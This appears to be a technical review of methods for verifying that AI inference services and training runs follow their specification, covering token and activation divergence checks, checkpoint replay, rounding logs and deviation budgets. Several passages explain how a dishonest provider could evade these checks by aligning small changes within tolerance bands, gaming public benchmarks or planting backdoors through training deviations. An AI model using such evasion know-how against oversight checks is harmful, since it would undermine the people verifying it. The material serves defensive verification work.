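Karvonen and colleagues tested both methods on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B (a mixture-of-experts model). They generated up to 512 tokens for each of 2,000 prompts, in nine configurations per model:

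- The reference was vLLM on one H200 GPU, in BF16, at temperature 1.
- Four honest variations used four H200s, one A100, four A100s, or one H200 with Hugging Face's software instead of vLLM.
- Four faulty configurations used 4-bit weights, an FP8 cache, a temperature of 1.1 or the wrong seed.

They also simulated a bug that picked 1% of tokens at random from the model's top 2 or top 32 candidates, regardless of their scores.

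To calibrate the checks, they split the tokens into two halves, one for fitting and one for testing. They clipped each score at a high percentile of the honest scores, averaged the scores over batches of tokens and fitted a classifier to the averages. They report its accuracy as an AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen faulty batch scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5. A stricter version counts only thresholds that reject at most 1% of honest batches. The table gives Token-DiFR's results on Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models, with the strict version in brackets:

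| Tokens averaged | 4-bit weights | FP8 cache | Wrong seed | Temperature 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.978 (0.792) | 0.832 (0.537) | 1.000 (0.998) | 0.528 (0.499) |
| 300 | 0.999 (0.977) | 0.922 (0.587) | 1.000 (1.000) | 0.556 (0.498) |
| 1,000 | 1.000 (1.000) | 0.979 (0.718) | 1.000 (1.000) | 0.624 (0.498) |
| 3,000 | 1.000 (1.000) | 0.998 (0.930) | 1.000 (1.000) | 0.702 (0.498) |
| 10,000 | 1.000 (1.000) | 1.000 (1.000) | 1.000 (1.000) | 0.769 (0.498) |

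The paper's headline result is that Token-DiFR detects 4-bit weights with an AUC above 0.999 within 300 tokens. That AUC covers all false-rejection rates, but a verifier who can tolerate only 1% false rejections would want closer to 1,000 tokens.

Activations reveal much more per token. Activation-DiFR reached an AUC above 0.999 for 4-bit weights with two tokens (0.985 on the strict version) and a perfect score with four. It needed 16 tokens to detect the FP8 cache almost as reliably. It can't detect a wrong seed or temperature because neither affects the activations for a given text. Its strict AUC for both stayed at about 0.51. The ordinary AUC for both was about 0.85 or higher, probably because the classifier picked up differences between GPUs, so the strict figures are more reliable.

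Two features of the design may make these results look better than they would in practice. The batches mix tokens from many replies, whereas the tokens in a single 300-token reply are related and probably carry less information. Karvonen and colleagues also tried several clipping levels for each fault and report that a good choice can cut the number of tokens needed more than fivefold. A verifier who doesn't know what fault to expect can't tune the clipping this way, but could run the check at several clipping levels in parallel.

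### When honest runs differ as much as faulty ones

On the two 8-billion-parameter models, the honest variations were so alike that pooling them barely weakened the check. Token-DiFR detected every faulty configuration within a few thousand tokens. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, pooling different GPUs hid the change in temperature and the bug that picked from the top 2. The raw scores show why:

| Qwen3-30B-A3B run | Average margin | Margin that 1 token in 1,000 exceeds | Tokens that match | Tokens the verifier's filters exclude |
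|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest: four H200s, vLLM | 0.00 | 0.72 | 98% | 0.11% |
| Honest: one A100, vLLM | 0.02 | 4.02 | 97% | 0.11% |
| Honest: one H200, Hugging Face | 0.06 | 5.24 | 95% | 0.24% |
| Temperature 1.1 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 99% | 0.40% |
| Bug, top 2 | 0.00 | 1.86 | 99% | 0.31% |
| FP8 cache | 0.02 | 1.80 | 96% | 0.40% |
| 4-bit weights | 0.05 | 3.07 | 93% | 1.14% |

An honest run on an A100 had larger margins on average than a run with the wrong temperature, and the same average as a run with the FP8 cache, to two decimal places. The check could still detect the FP8 cache, probably because more of the A100's average came from a few very large margins, which clipping reduces.

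Hugging Face's software was a bigger problem. Karvonen and colleagues describe its largest margins as similar in size to those of the FP8 cache, but in their table its largest margins are well above those of both the FP8 cache and the 4-bit weights. They therefore left these runs out of the honest pool for the main results on this model. They let the customer decide whether Hugging Face's software is a legitimate way to run the model. If it is, the band has to be wide enough to include it, and the AUCs in the earlier table no longer apply.

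When the verifier used the same GPU type, software and division of work as the provider, Token-DiFR detected even the smallest changes on this model within a few thousand tokens. For providers whose setup isn't known, Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the verifier deliberately introduce a small fault, such as an FP8 cache, on one reference machine and accept any deviation up to that size. The verifier then doesn't have to measure every honest configuration, but it also has to accept a provider that really does use an FP8 cache.

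*IMMACULATE* (2026) measures distances from an idealized full-precision run instead of a run on one particular machine. According to the paper, honest rounding should produce a stable, predictable distribution of distances, and quantization and substituted models should stand out from it. The Hugging Face runs suggest that this prediction has to be tested for each model and each program that serves it.

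The same difficulty came up when Karvonen and colleagues audited five public services offering Llama-3.1-8B in November 2025. They sent 2,000 prompts at temperature zero and compared the replies with local runs in BF16, in FP8, with an FP8 cache and with 4-bit weights. Groq's divergence scores fell between those for BF16 and the FP8 cache, and Silicon Flow's were close to FP8, both consistent with what the companies advertise. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra diverged more. Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older prompt template, which probably explains much of the gap. A high divergence score therefore shows that a service departs from the verifier's specification, but not that its model is worse.

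*Detecting 4-Bit Adversaries at the Token Level* tested Token-DiFR on models built to behave well at full precision and maliciously once quantized. With a full-precision reference, the check flagged both malicious and honest 4-bit versions of three small models in two 4-bit formats. Calibrating against an honest model at the same precision removed the false alarms, and the check still caught every malicious version tested. The calibration set has to match what the provider promised, because flagging the honest 4-bit versions would have been correct if the provider had promised full precision.

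### Why averaging works, and when it doesn't

When a faulty model produces the same token as the correct one, that token gives the verifier no evidence. With an FP8 cache, about 96% of tokens match, so the verifier has to find a small difference in the average over many tokens.

Suppose a fault raises the average margin by Δ, and the margins of individual tokens have standard deviation σ. The average margin over *n* independent tokens has standard deviation σ/√*n*, so the shift is detectable once Δ is several times σ/√*n*. The number of tokens needed therefore grows as (σ/Δ)², and detecting a shift half as large takes four times as many tokens.

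The published scores for Llama-3.1-8B allow a rough check. Honest margins averaged close to 0 with a standard deviation of 0.04, and 4-bit margins averaged 0.04 with a standard deviation of 0.21. To keep both false rejections and false acceptances at 1%, each average should be 2.33 of its own standard errors away from the threshold, which gives

*n* = (2.33 × (0.04 + 0.21) / 0.04)² ≈ 210.

That agrees with the experiments, where detecting large faults took 100 to 500 tokens. The FP8 cache shifts the average by only about 0.01, and detecting subtle changes like this took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

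Averaging removes only the noise that changes from token to token. If an honest A100 always adds 0.02 to the average margin, using ten times as many tokens measures that 0.02 more precisely but doesn't reduce it. A band wide enough to accept the A100 will therefore miss a fault that adds less than 0.02. In the results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the strict AUC for the wrong temperature was no better at 10,000 tokens than at 100.

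A passing average also applies only to the whole batch. A batch of 5,000 to 10,000 tokens contains many replies, so a provider that altered one of them would barely move the average.

### Rare changes need a different statistic

If a fault affects a fraction *q* of the tokens and adds a margin *M* to each, it raises the average by only *qM*. The number of tokens needed to detect it grows as 1/*q*², so a fault that is ten times rarer takes a hundred times as many tokens. Counting large margins takes fewer tokens. If honest runs almost never produce them, the verifier has a 95% chance of seeing at least one after about 3/*q* tokens.

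For example, suppose one token in 1,000 is wrong by a margin of 5, and the noise per token is 0.25. The average margin rises by 0.005, and detecting that rise with 1% false positives and 1% false negatives takes about 54,000 tokens. Looking for a single large margin takes about 3,000 tokens. Honest runs also produce some large margins, so the verifier has to compare the number in the tested run with the number in honest runs.

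Karvonen and colleagues used a statistic of this kind on the bug that the ordinary average had failed to detect. They set every margin below the 99.99th percentile to zero, capped the largest ones and averaged the result. With 10,000 tokens, this separated the buggy runs perfectly from the honest pool at a false-rejection rate of 1%. It probably worked because the bug produced more tokens that the verifier's filters exclude, and each of these counts as a very large margin. In 10,000 tokens, the bug produced about 31 of them, while the honest vLLM runs produced between 1 and 12 (last column of the table of raw scores). The wrong temperature produced about 40, so the same statistic may detect that too.

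This statistic does worse on quantization, which causes many small deviations and few large ones. Karvonen and colleagues recommend computing several scores, since they all come from the same forward pass. The permitted error rate must then apply to all the scores combined.

### Checks that need only the text

Cross-entropy is the simplest check that doesn't need the seed. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the verifier's model gives to the claimed token. In the three-word example, the probabilities are 58% for "tea", 39% for "coffee" and 3% for "juice", so the cross-entropies are 0.54, 0.94 and 3.54. "Coffee" is an ordinary result by this measure, whatever the seed. A long reply has a huge number of versions with a normal average cross-entropy, and the provider can send any of them and pass the check.

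To detect some faults, including quantization, cross-entropy needed about five to ten times as many tokens as Token-DiFR. Cross-entropy also depends on the subject of the text, because a list of consecutive numbers is more predictable than a list of random ones even when the model is working correctly. Karvonen and colleagues fooled it easily by adjusting the temperature of a quantized Llama model so that its average cross-entropy matched the reference. Detection then fell almost to chance, while Token-DiFR worked as before. But on Qwen3-30B-A3B, with different GPUs in the honest pool, cross-entropy was better than Token-DiFR's average margin at detecting the temperature of 1.1 and both simulated bugs. It suits the temperature change because a higher temperature directly raises the share of unlikely tokens.

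Other tests compare whole replies. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) takes one reply per prompt from the service and typically 100 from a local copy of the model, then ranks the service's reply among them by score. If the service runs the same model, every rank is equally likely, so the ranks over many prompts should be evenly spread. The prompts look like ordinary traffic, which makes it hard for a provider to recognize the test and send it to the proper model. But the test couldn't reliably distinguish 8-bit models from unquantized ones.

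To allow for the sampling settings and hidden prompts that honest providers choose, *API-TAIL* calibrates on replies generated locally under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations. For each reply it computes

*z* = Σ(*s* − *H*) / √(Σσ²),

where *s* is how surprising each token is to the claimed model, *H* is how surprising a token at that point should be on average, and σ² is the variance. The test then finds the single temperature that brings the sum of *z* over all the replies closest to zero. This absorbs settings that shift every reply in the same direction. Finally it counts the replies with *z* still above 3, and it flags the service if the count exceeds a threshold. For 200 replies, the threshold was between 5 and 8.

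None of the 26 honest services tested had a false-alarm rate above 6.9%. When a cheaper model wrote 10% of the replies, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. The rank test and an earlier test by Gao, Liang and Guestrin, which compares two sets of replies position by position, detected none of this substitution on short replies once they had to allow for the same legitimate configurations. The API-TAIL paper used its own adaptations of both tests, so their original developers might get better results from them.

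On long replies, API-TAIL almost never detected when the provider substituted the previous release of the same model, as served by the model's developer. Services that used 4-bit weights nearly always passed on short replies. When the calibration left out configurations that penalize repeated words, the test flagged the developer's own service 27% of the time. An audit costs under $0.16 in API charges and takes a few minutes on one GPU, so a customer could use it to decide which providers to investigate further.

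Some developers check only how well a service performs. Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, released a test suite for other companies' servers alongside Kimi K2.6. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* explains that customers had reported odd benchmark scores, many of them caused by wrong sampling settings. The suite first checks that a service enforces the right settings, then runs benchmarks in mathematics, image understanding and the use of software tools. One set of long mathematics problems is meant to expose cache bugs and quantization damage that short tests miss. A full run takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. The suite can find faults that make the model noticeably worse, but a substitute model with similar scores would pass. A provider might also pass by recognizing the public benchmark questions and using the proper model only for those.

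## Checking training steps

In training, a rounding difference changes the weights, and every later step starts from those weights. Two people who train the same model on the same data with different GPUs can therefore end up with different models, even if neither has cheated. When a verifier re-runs a reply, by contrast, a rounding difference doesn't affect the rest of the reply unless it changes a token.

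### How honest runs drift apart

Suppose each training step adds a new difference of 10⁻⁷ between two runs and enlarges the existing difference by 0.1%. These numbers are invented, but they show how quickly the gap can grow. After *t* steps it is

*e*ₜ = 10⁻⁷ × (1.001^*t* − 1) / 0.001,

which comes to about 10⁻⁵ after 100 steps and about 2 after 10,000. Without the enlargement, it would be only 0.001 after 10,000 steps.

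In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) found that extremely small changes early in training reliably made otherwise identical runs diverge, but that runs quickly became less sensitive to such changes as training went on. An early stretch of training may therefore need a wider tolerance band than a late one.

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, measured how far repeated training drifts from the original. They trained ResNet-20, a small image classifier, for 78,000 steps, then repeated the training from the same starting weights with the same batches of data. They divided the difference between the original and repeated weights by the distance between two independently trained models. This ratio was about 0.001 for a single step and about 0.96 for the whole run, so the copy ended up almost as far from the original as an unrelated model would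 be. Turning on the software's deterministic operations reduced the whole-run ratio to 0.57, but slowed training and lowered accuracy by more than a percentage point. On the larger ResNet-50, deterministic operations didn't reduce the drift.

Training was more reproducible with later software on a single type of GPU. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) got identical weights whenever they repeated a run on the same type. Runs across three types still diverged, even with the same software version, random seed and deterministic settings.

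### Restarting from a checkpoint

A verifier can keep the drift small by repeating short segments instead of the whole run:

1. During training, the prover saves a checkpoint every *k* steps. It holds the weights, the optimizer's state (such as running averages of past updates) and whatever else the next step depends on. The prover publishes a hash that commits it to the checkpoints.
2. The verifier picks a segment, loads the prover's checkpoint from the start of it and repeats the *k* steps on the same batches.
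3. The verifier compares the resulting weights with the prover's next checkpoint.

The verifier starts from the prover's saved weights, so drift from earlier segments no longer affects the comparison. In the invented example, a verifier who repeats 100 steps has to allow for a difference of 10⁻⁵ instead of 2. This tolerance applies only to the recomputed weights. The saved weights at the end of one segment must be identical to those at the start of the next, which a hash can check.

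However, restarting also lets dishonest changes accumulate. A prover can shift the weights by the full tolerance in one segment, and the verifier will accept the shifted weights as the starting point for the next. If the tolerance is δ and the run has 200 segments, shifts in the same direction could add up to 200δ, or more if training enlarges them.

Shorter segments have less drift but require more storage. Jia and colleagues found that one checkpoint per epoch (a full pass through the training data, here 390 steps) was enough to keep the honest error well below the distance between independent models. Developers commonly save checkpoints that often anyway.

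Replay can establish facts about training that tests of the finished model can't. *OVIG* (2026) points out that watermarks and similar evidence in a model's behavior don't show that the provider followed the declared training process. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that states check each other's training by re-running parts of it. The operator would give the full record of a run to a data center that both sides trust, and the data center could then confirm the model's architecture, settings and data.

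### Proof-of-learning and its threshold

Jia and colleagues developed checkpoint replay into a protocol called proof-of-learning. They wanted a way for a model's owner to prove they had trained it, and for a company to check work it had given to outside machines. The prover logs the weights every *k* steps, the training examples in each batch, a signature of those examples, and settings such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each update.

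The verifier first checks the run's starting weights. If the prover claims they were random, a statistical test compares each layer with the claimed distribution. ResNet-20 failed this test after an average of seven training steps, so someone who had stolen a trained model couldn't pass it off as a random start. If the prover started from an existing model, that model needs its own proof.

Next, the verifier ranks the segments in each epoch by how far the weights moved, repeats the few that moved furthest, and accepts each one if

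‖*W*(replayed) − *W*(logged)‖ ≤ δ.

Jia and colleagues chose to check the largest updates because honest training tends to move in small steps, whereas a forged log is likely to contain jumps. The threshold δ has to be larger than any honest replay error and smaller than the distance between two independently trained models. For single steps of ResNet-20, these conditions allow any δ from about 0.001 to 1 on the scale above, which hardly narrows the choice. They suggest, as one rule of thumb, setting δ to the average size of a few updates.

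Later work, which Srivastava and colleagues cite, showed that a dishonest prover could exploit a fixed δ to get a forged log accepted.

### Judging the error against the update

A distance that is negligible for one segment can be larger than everything another segment was supposed to do. Suppose δ is 0.01, and compare an early segment with a late one, when the learning rate has fallen:

| | Early segment | Late segment |
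|---|---|---|
| How far honest training moves the weights | 2.0 | 0.008 |
| δ as a share of that movement | 0.5% | 125% |
| Prover skips the segment and returns the old weights | Rejected | Accepted |
| Permitted error if the limit is 1% of the movement | 0.02 | 0.00008 |

In the late segment, a prover who did no training at all would be only 0.008 from the right answer. Checking the largest updates doesn't solve this, because it leaves out the segments where δ is too loose. The verifier should instead limit the ratio

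‖*W*(replayed) − *W*(logged)‖ / (distance the segment moved).

*SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) uses a relative error of this kind and sets its limit by repeating segments of the verifier's own honest run. It also picks the segments to check at random, using a number generated only after the prover has committed to the checkpoints. If a tenth of the segments are fabricated, 29 checks give at least a 95% chance of catching one. This figure applies only to segments that the prover made up entirely, since smaller changes can stay within the limit.

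Nguyen and colleagues combined these spot-checks with a statistical test of the gradients, which give the direction and size of the change to each weight. The test detected provers who reversed enough of the gradients, but it could not distinguish honest runs from fabricated ones that reused genuine statistics. Only repeating the computation exposed those fabrications. The full system rejected between 0 and 4.4% of honest runs, depending on the network. The networks had at most 500,000 parameters, so the results provide little evidence about large models.

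A relative limit can also reject honest work when the updates are very small. Storing a weight slightly above 1 in FP32 can change it by up to 6 × 10⁻⁸, however small the update, so this rounding error becomes larger relative to the update as the update shrinks. The verifier can repeat more steps so that the weights move further, but that also gives the drift more time to grow.

### Recording which way numbers rounded

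Srivastava and colleagues tried to remove the numerical differences between GPUs instead of allowing for them. In their scheme, both sides compute in 64-bit precision and round each layer's output to 32 bits. The 64-bit values differ between GPUs only in their last digits, so rounding usually makes them identical.

Rounding fails to make two GPUs' results match when they fall just on either side of the midpoint between two 32-bit numbers. For example, if results were rounded to two decimal places, one GPU might get 0.1249999, which rounds to 0.12, and the other 0.1250001, which rounds to 0.13. The trainer therefore logs whether it rounded up or down, and the auditor rounds the same way.

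The auditor shouldn't copy every rounding decision, though. If the trainer gets 0.1200001 and rounds down to 0.12, an auditor with 0.1199999 has to round up to match, because rounding down would give 0.11. The trainer therefore logs a direction only for results far enough from a 32-bit number, and marks the rest for the auditor to round normally.

The team tested the scheme by training ResNet-50 from scratch and fine-tuning GPT-2, a language model with 117 million parameters. Every pairing of the three GPU types gave identical weights with rounding and the log together, but not with rounding alone. The auditor corrected only about 20 to 25 numbers per training step, fewer than one in ten million of those logged. Rounding to 27 bits instead of 32 removed the need for corrections in these tests, though there were too few runs to show that it always would.

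Since nobody can predict which decisions will be needed, the trainer has to store them all. After compression, the log took up 20 MB per step for GPT-2 and 96 MB for ResNet-50, or roughly 43 GB and 7.5 TB over the full runs. In an unoptimized prototype, training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long and auditing 1.3 to 1.7 times as long.

If correct training always produces identical weights, the two sides can compare hashes of their checkpoints. If the final hashes differ, a binary search finds the first checkpoint where they disagree, much as TAO narrows a dispute to one operator. A tolerance check would accept a small difference at that checkpoint and let it carry into the next segment.

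The log still lets a dishonest trainer choose the rounding direction where both results are close to the halfway point, and the auditor will copy that choice. Srivastava and colleagues argue that the trainer can't use this to plant an arbitrary backdoor, because every model reachable this way still comes from the agreed data and settings. They also expect the number of reachable models to be limited. But 25 choices per step over ResNet-50's 78,200 steps is about two million choices, each of which moves one number by a single unit in its last digit. The researchers leave the effect of making these choices deliberately to future work.

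A newer approach makes the arithmetic identical across different hardware. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) released a language model with 1.6 billion parameters, along with its training data and a checkpoint for every 100 steps. Anyone can repeat any training step bit for bit on an Nvidia GPU, an Apple chip or an ordinary processor. The software adds numbers in the same fixed order on every machine, never fuses a multiplication with an addition, and computes each random number from the seed and the number's position. The order of the data doesn't depend on the number of GPUs, so one machine can repeat a step that a whole cluster ran.

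Fixing the order removes the need for a rounding log or a tolerance, but it is slower than the order each chip would normally use. *OVIG* notes more generally that methods for exact replay can raise costs or change the normal training environment. Repeating the whole run is also too much work for one auditor, so Donaghy and colleagues want many people to certify different steps. They aim to cover every step because a few training examples can be enough to plant a backdoor, and checking only a small sample of steps could easily miss them.

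### A budget for the whole run

Where exact replay isn't practical, a verifier can limit the total deviation it accepts over a run. Ge and colleagues do this for differentially private training, the method mentioned earlier that adds noise to protect people's data. The method shrinks each example's gradient to a length of at most *C*, the clipping norm, then averages the gradients and adds the noise. The untrusted GPU computes the average, and the protected area of the CPU adds the noise, updates the weights and makes the random checks.

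On a checked step, the CPU measures the deviation

*z* = ‖*g*(GPU) − *g*(CPU)‖ / *C*,

where *g* is the averaged gradient. For RoBERTa, a language model that the team fine-tuned to classify pairs of sentences, the rules are:

- If *z* is at most 0.0016, the CPU accepts the step and adds *z* to a running total. It stops the run if the total exceeds 0.088.
- If *z* is larger, the CPU repeats the calculation in 64-bit precision. It accepts a deviation of up to 0.01185 from the new result, but counts the step as ambiguous. The 26th ambiguous step stops the run.
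- If the deviation from the 64-bit result is larger still, the run stops at once.

The second rule allows for the rare honest steps with unusually large differences. Small deviations add up in the running total, so repeated ones can fail the check even though each would pass by itself.

The GPU has to submit its gradient before the CPU randomly decides whether to check that step. If the GPU received the decision first, it could compute the gradient correctly on the checked steps and deviate on the others, keeping the running total low. Because the decision comes afterwards, every deviation has a 10% chance of counting towards the limits, whatever pattern the GPU follows, so the total from the checked steps is also evidence about the unchecked ones.

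From these limits, Ge and colleagues calculate a budget for all the deviation that can pass within the tolerances, on checked and unchecked steps together. The table compares it with what the wider tolerance would allow if the GPU could use it in full on every step:

| Model | Steps in one run | Largest deviation accepted per step | Total if used on every step | Whole-run budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
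| RoBERTa | 14,210 | 0.01185 | 168 | 5.48 |
| GPT-2 | 6,570 | 0.00489 | 32 | 9.50 |
| Image classifier (CIFAR-10) | 5,000 | 0.00146 | 7.3 | 2.51 |

The budgets are in units of the clipping norm *C*, which is the longest an honest average gradient can be. For example, a dishonest GPU could use up RoBERTa's budget by deviating by 0.001 units on each of 5,480 steps.

Each budget has a failure probability of 0.05, meaning the chance that a GPU exceeds the budget and the run is still accepted is at most 5%. The false-rejection rate is separate and depends on how honest runs behave.

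The bound holds even if the GPU adapts its strategy as training proceeds, and whether or not dishonest deviations look like honest ones. It assumes that the protected part of the CPU is secure, the random decisions are independent, and nothing reveals a decision before the GPU submits its gradient. It also depends on the checking rate. With the same limits, the image classifier's budget rises from 2.51 to 5.05 if the CPU checks 5% of steps, and to 12.66 if it checks 2%.

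A budget in clipping norms doesn't directly show how much a model could change. Ge and colleagues tested this effect by steering a model towards a chosen target. In their tests, one unit of small deviations had about the same effect as one completely forged gradient, so RoBERTa's budget equals between five and six forged steps. This conversion comes from experiments and isn't part of the guarantee. The unit also doesn't shrink when the honest gradient is small, so a deviation of 0.0016 can be a large share of a small update. The whole-run limit reduces this problem, because deviations on small updates count towards the same total.

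The budget doesn't cover deviations that exceed the tolerances, and the CPU catches them only if it checks the step where they occur. It has a 99.5% chance of catching at least one of 50 such steps, but only a 10% chance of catching a single one. In tests, forging 50 steps raised a model's score by less than one point on every task but one, where the gain was 2.3 points. A company that wants a more accurate model would gain little from forging steps. But Ge and colleagues calculate that forged steps aimed at one person's data could, in the worst case, make the privacy loss hundreds of times larger, and their experiments don't rule out such an attack.

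## Measuring how much tampering fits inside a band

Ge and colleagues' budget limits how far a dishonest GPU can push a training run, but they needed separate experiments to find out how a push of that size affects the model. Every tolerance band leaves the same question open, because the threshold τ limits the size of a deviation without measuring its effect, which is what people who rely on the model care about.

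Slack, the set of deliberate changes that a check accepts, can be written as

*A*(τ) = {Δ : *y* + Δ is within τ of the reference},

where *y* is the honest result and Δ is the prover's change. The shape of this set depends on how the check measures distance. A limit on the overall length of the difference gives a ball, so the prover can spread a change over all the numbers or put it all into one. A separate limit on each number gives a box. The percentile profiles in *TAO* give a more complicated shape, because a few numbers can be far off only if most are close.

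The harm that the slack permits is a different quantity:

*H*(τ) = the largest |*s*(*y* + Δ) − *s*(*y*)| for any Δ in *A*(τ).

Here *s* is an outcome that matters to the verifier, such as the top token's lead over the runner-up. *H* depends on both τ and how strongly *s* responds to a change in the direction that affects it most, so a band of one part in a thousand may be harmless for one model and dangerous for another. A verifier can read τ from the specification, but has to analyze or attack the model to estimate *H*.

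### Random and aligned errors

Suppose a check compares *d* numbers whose honest errors are independent, with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The model then multiplies each number by either 1/√*d* or −1/√*d*, in a fixed pattern, and adds the results to get a score.

- Honest errors mostly cancel. Each one adds σ²/*d* to the variance of the score, so the total variance is σ² and the score typically moves by σ.
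- A dishonest prover can also change every number by σ, but match the sign of each change to the sign of its weight. Each change then adds σ/√*d*, and the score moves by *d* × σ/√*d* = σ√*d*.

With *d* = 4,096, a common number of activations per token, the aligned changes move the score 64 times as far as the honest errors. Both have a length of about σ√*d*, so a check on length can't distinguish them. No other change of that length could move this score further, because the weights have a length of 1.

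Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved a similar result for programs that sort inputs into classes. To change a linear classifier's label, random noise has to be about √*d* times as large as the smallest chosen change that would do so, where *d* is the number of input dimensions. The same holds for nonlinear classifiers if the boundary between classes is close enough to flat. An adversary who can use only *m* randomly selected directions needs a change about √(*d*/*m*) times the smallest one. With 1% of the directions that factor is 10, so even limited control is much more effective than random noise. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) gives a linear example with 2,500 dimensions, in which the classifier tolerated random noise at least 15 times as large as chosen noise.

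In language models, too, chosen changes do much more damage than random ones of the same size. Shi and colleagues altered the activations passed between two parts of three recent models running in BF16. The changes were 0.4 to 0.9% of the activations' length, depending on the model, and about 90% of the differences between honest runs on an A100 and an H100 were no larger. Random changes of this size left scores in mathematics, programming and instruction-following within about five points of normal. Changes of the same size, chosen to make the model stop early, cut the scores from 71–98% to 10% or less.

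### Where the example's assumptions fail

The factor of 64 holds only if honest errors are equally large everywhere, and they aren't. Shi and colleagues measured how much of the squared error between GPUs fell in the noisiest 1% of activation coordinates. The right-hand column below shows roughly how this changes the example. The calculation assumes that the check limits each number to its own usual error, that errors within the noisiest 1% are all the same size, and that errors within the rest are too.

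| Model | Squared error in the noisiest 1% | Aligned effect relative to honest effect, *d* = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 14.7% | 61 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 36.6% | 55 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 86.6% | 29 |

If the check limits only the deviation's overall length, the factor stays at 64 for all three models, because the prover can move the whole deviation from the noisy coordinates to the quiet ones. A check on the distribution of errors can detect this shift. On Gemma, the comparisons from *TAO* rejected about half of the runs with random noise, although the noise had the usual length and did almost no harm. If the goal is to catch harm, those rejections were false alarms, and the early stops that passed other checks were missed detections.

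Errors in honest runs may also be correlated. Tensor cores that cut off surplus digits push positive sums in the same direction, so honest runs can move a score by more than σ, which lowers the ratio. Uneven weights also lower the ratio if the check limits each number separately. For example, if only 100 of the 4,096 numbers affect the score, and all affect it equally, the ratio is 10.

Other differences from the example raise the risk. A prover who controls the activations for a 1,000-token prompt can change about four million numbers. The formula gives a ratio of about 2,000 for that many, though most of them have little influence on any one token. Later layers can also amplify a change, and a fixed linear score doesn't account for this.

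### Decisions with a narrow margin

A deviation changes which token the model picks only if it moves the scores by more than the gap between the top two candidates. Yuan and others note in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) that this is why most rounding differences leave the text unchanged. Cooper and colleagues found that where honest GPUs picked different tokens in BF16, the median gap was 0.125 nats, so the second choice was about 88% as likely as the top token. In FP32, the median gap at such points was about 10⁻⁵.

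Aligned changes can reverse wider leads than honest rounding can. Suppose the score in the example is the top token's lead and σ is 0.001. Honest rounding can easily reverse a lead of 0.0005 but would practically never reverse one of 0.05, which is 50 standard deviations. An aligned change can reverse any lead up to 0.064. The narrowest leads are still the easiest to reverse. Attacks on BERT-large that stayed within *TAO*'s worst-case bound succeeded most often when the target was a close runner-up.

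A changed token isn't always harmful. Yuan and others give the example of "the" becoming "that", which may not change the final answer. But if a model answers only "approve" or "reject", changing that one token changes the answer. The verifier therefore has to choose an outcome *s* that fits the model's use, and test both typical requests and those where *s* is closest to changing.

### Harmful changes the size of honest error

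In their March 2026 study of auditable training and inference, Jin and colleagues measured honest error and harmful changes on the same scale, as a fraction of the length of the array. They used two language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B, and two image models. They measured honest error by running blocks of layers on a GPU, recomputing them in a protected area of a CPU, and taking the difference between the results.

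For the activation test, the researchers searched for the smallest changes that would alter a model's prediction, either to any other answer or to a specific one. The simulated provider could alter the activations at every boundary between blocks. In many configurations, the changes it needed in BF16 were about as small as the error in honest runs, or smaller. A threshold wide enough to accept honest runs would also have accepted these changes.

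FP32 reduced the honest error by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, which put it far below the smallest harmful change Jin and colleagues found in any configuration. This gap is why they treat FP32 as the minimum for verifying inference. FP64 widens the gap further than a verifier needs. Alignment is still possible in FP32, but it can reverse only much smaller leads. In the earlier example, reducing σ from 0.001 to 0.000001 reduces the largest lead that an aligned change can reverse from 0.064 to 0.000064. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* also found less honest variation in FP32. Changing the batch size altered at least one token in 3.7% of comparisons in FP16 and in none in FP32.

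The smallest harmful changes were to activations near the end of the network, because few layers separate them from the output. Larger blocks gave the provider fewer places to intervene, so the smallest harmful change grew. But they also increased the honest error, because the verifier had to recompute more layers in a row.

The parameter test gave a better result for BF16. The simulated provider altered the weights during training, either to plant a backdoor or to make the model misclassify a chosen example. These changes had to be orders of magnitude larger than the error from honestly recomputing a block of training steps. Jin and colleagues searched for changes that affected a single example, which should require less tampering than a backdoor that works on many. However, they compared the total change with the error in one block. A provider who deviates slightly in the same direction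 over hundreds of blocks might get much closer to the total change needed without failing any single check.

A better search might find smaller changes than the smallest ones found in either test. This wouldn't affect the conclusion for BF16 activations, since the changes already found overlap with honest error. For FP32 activations and for the weights, the safety margin is an experimental result and could shrink.

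To tamper within BF16's honest error, a provider must find a suitable change while the customer waits, which may keep such tampering rare today. Jin and colleagues call this time limit a practical mitigation, not a security guarantee. A provider might have enough time if it has a faster search, a predictable prompt or a job that the customer leaves running overnight, and a minimum search time cannot be calculated from τ. Jin and colleagues therefore recommend FP32 without relying on the time limit.

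### How accepted changes add up

Each layer in a layer-by-layer check, like a replayed training segment, usually starts from the prover's own previous output. Later layers can therefore enlarge an accepted change without any further deviation. *A Note on Non-Composability of Layerwise Approximate Verification for Neural Inference* (Zamir, 2026) proves that for any network of a standard type, there is another that computes exactly the same function, but whose output a dishonest prover can set to any value in a wide range while staying within tolerance at every layer. In a 20-layer example with a tolerance of 0.001, this second network needs only weights of ordinary size.

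The two networks give identical answers in honest use, so benchmark tests can't distinguish them. Zamir therefore warns against assuming that the model's builder acted innocently. The theorem doesn't show that ordinary models have this weakness, so the danger is greatest when the prover also supplied the model.

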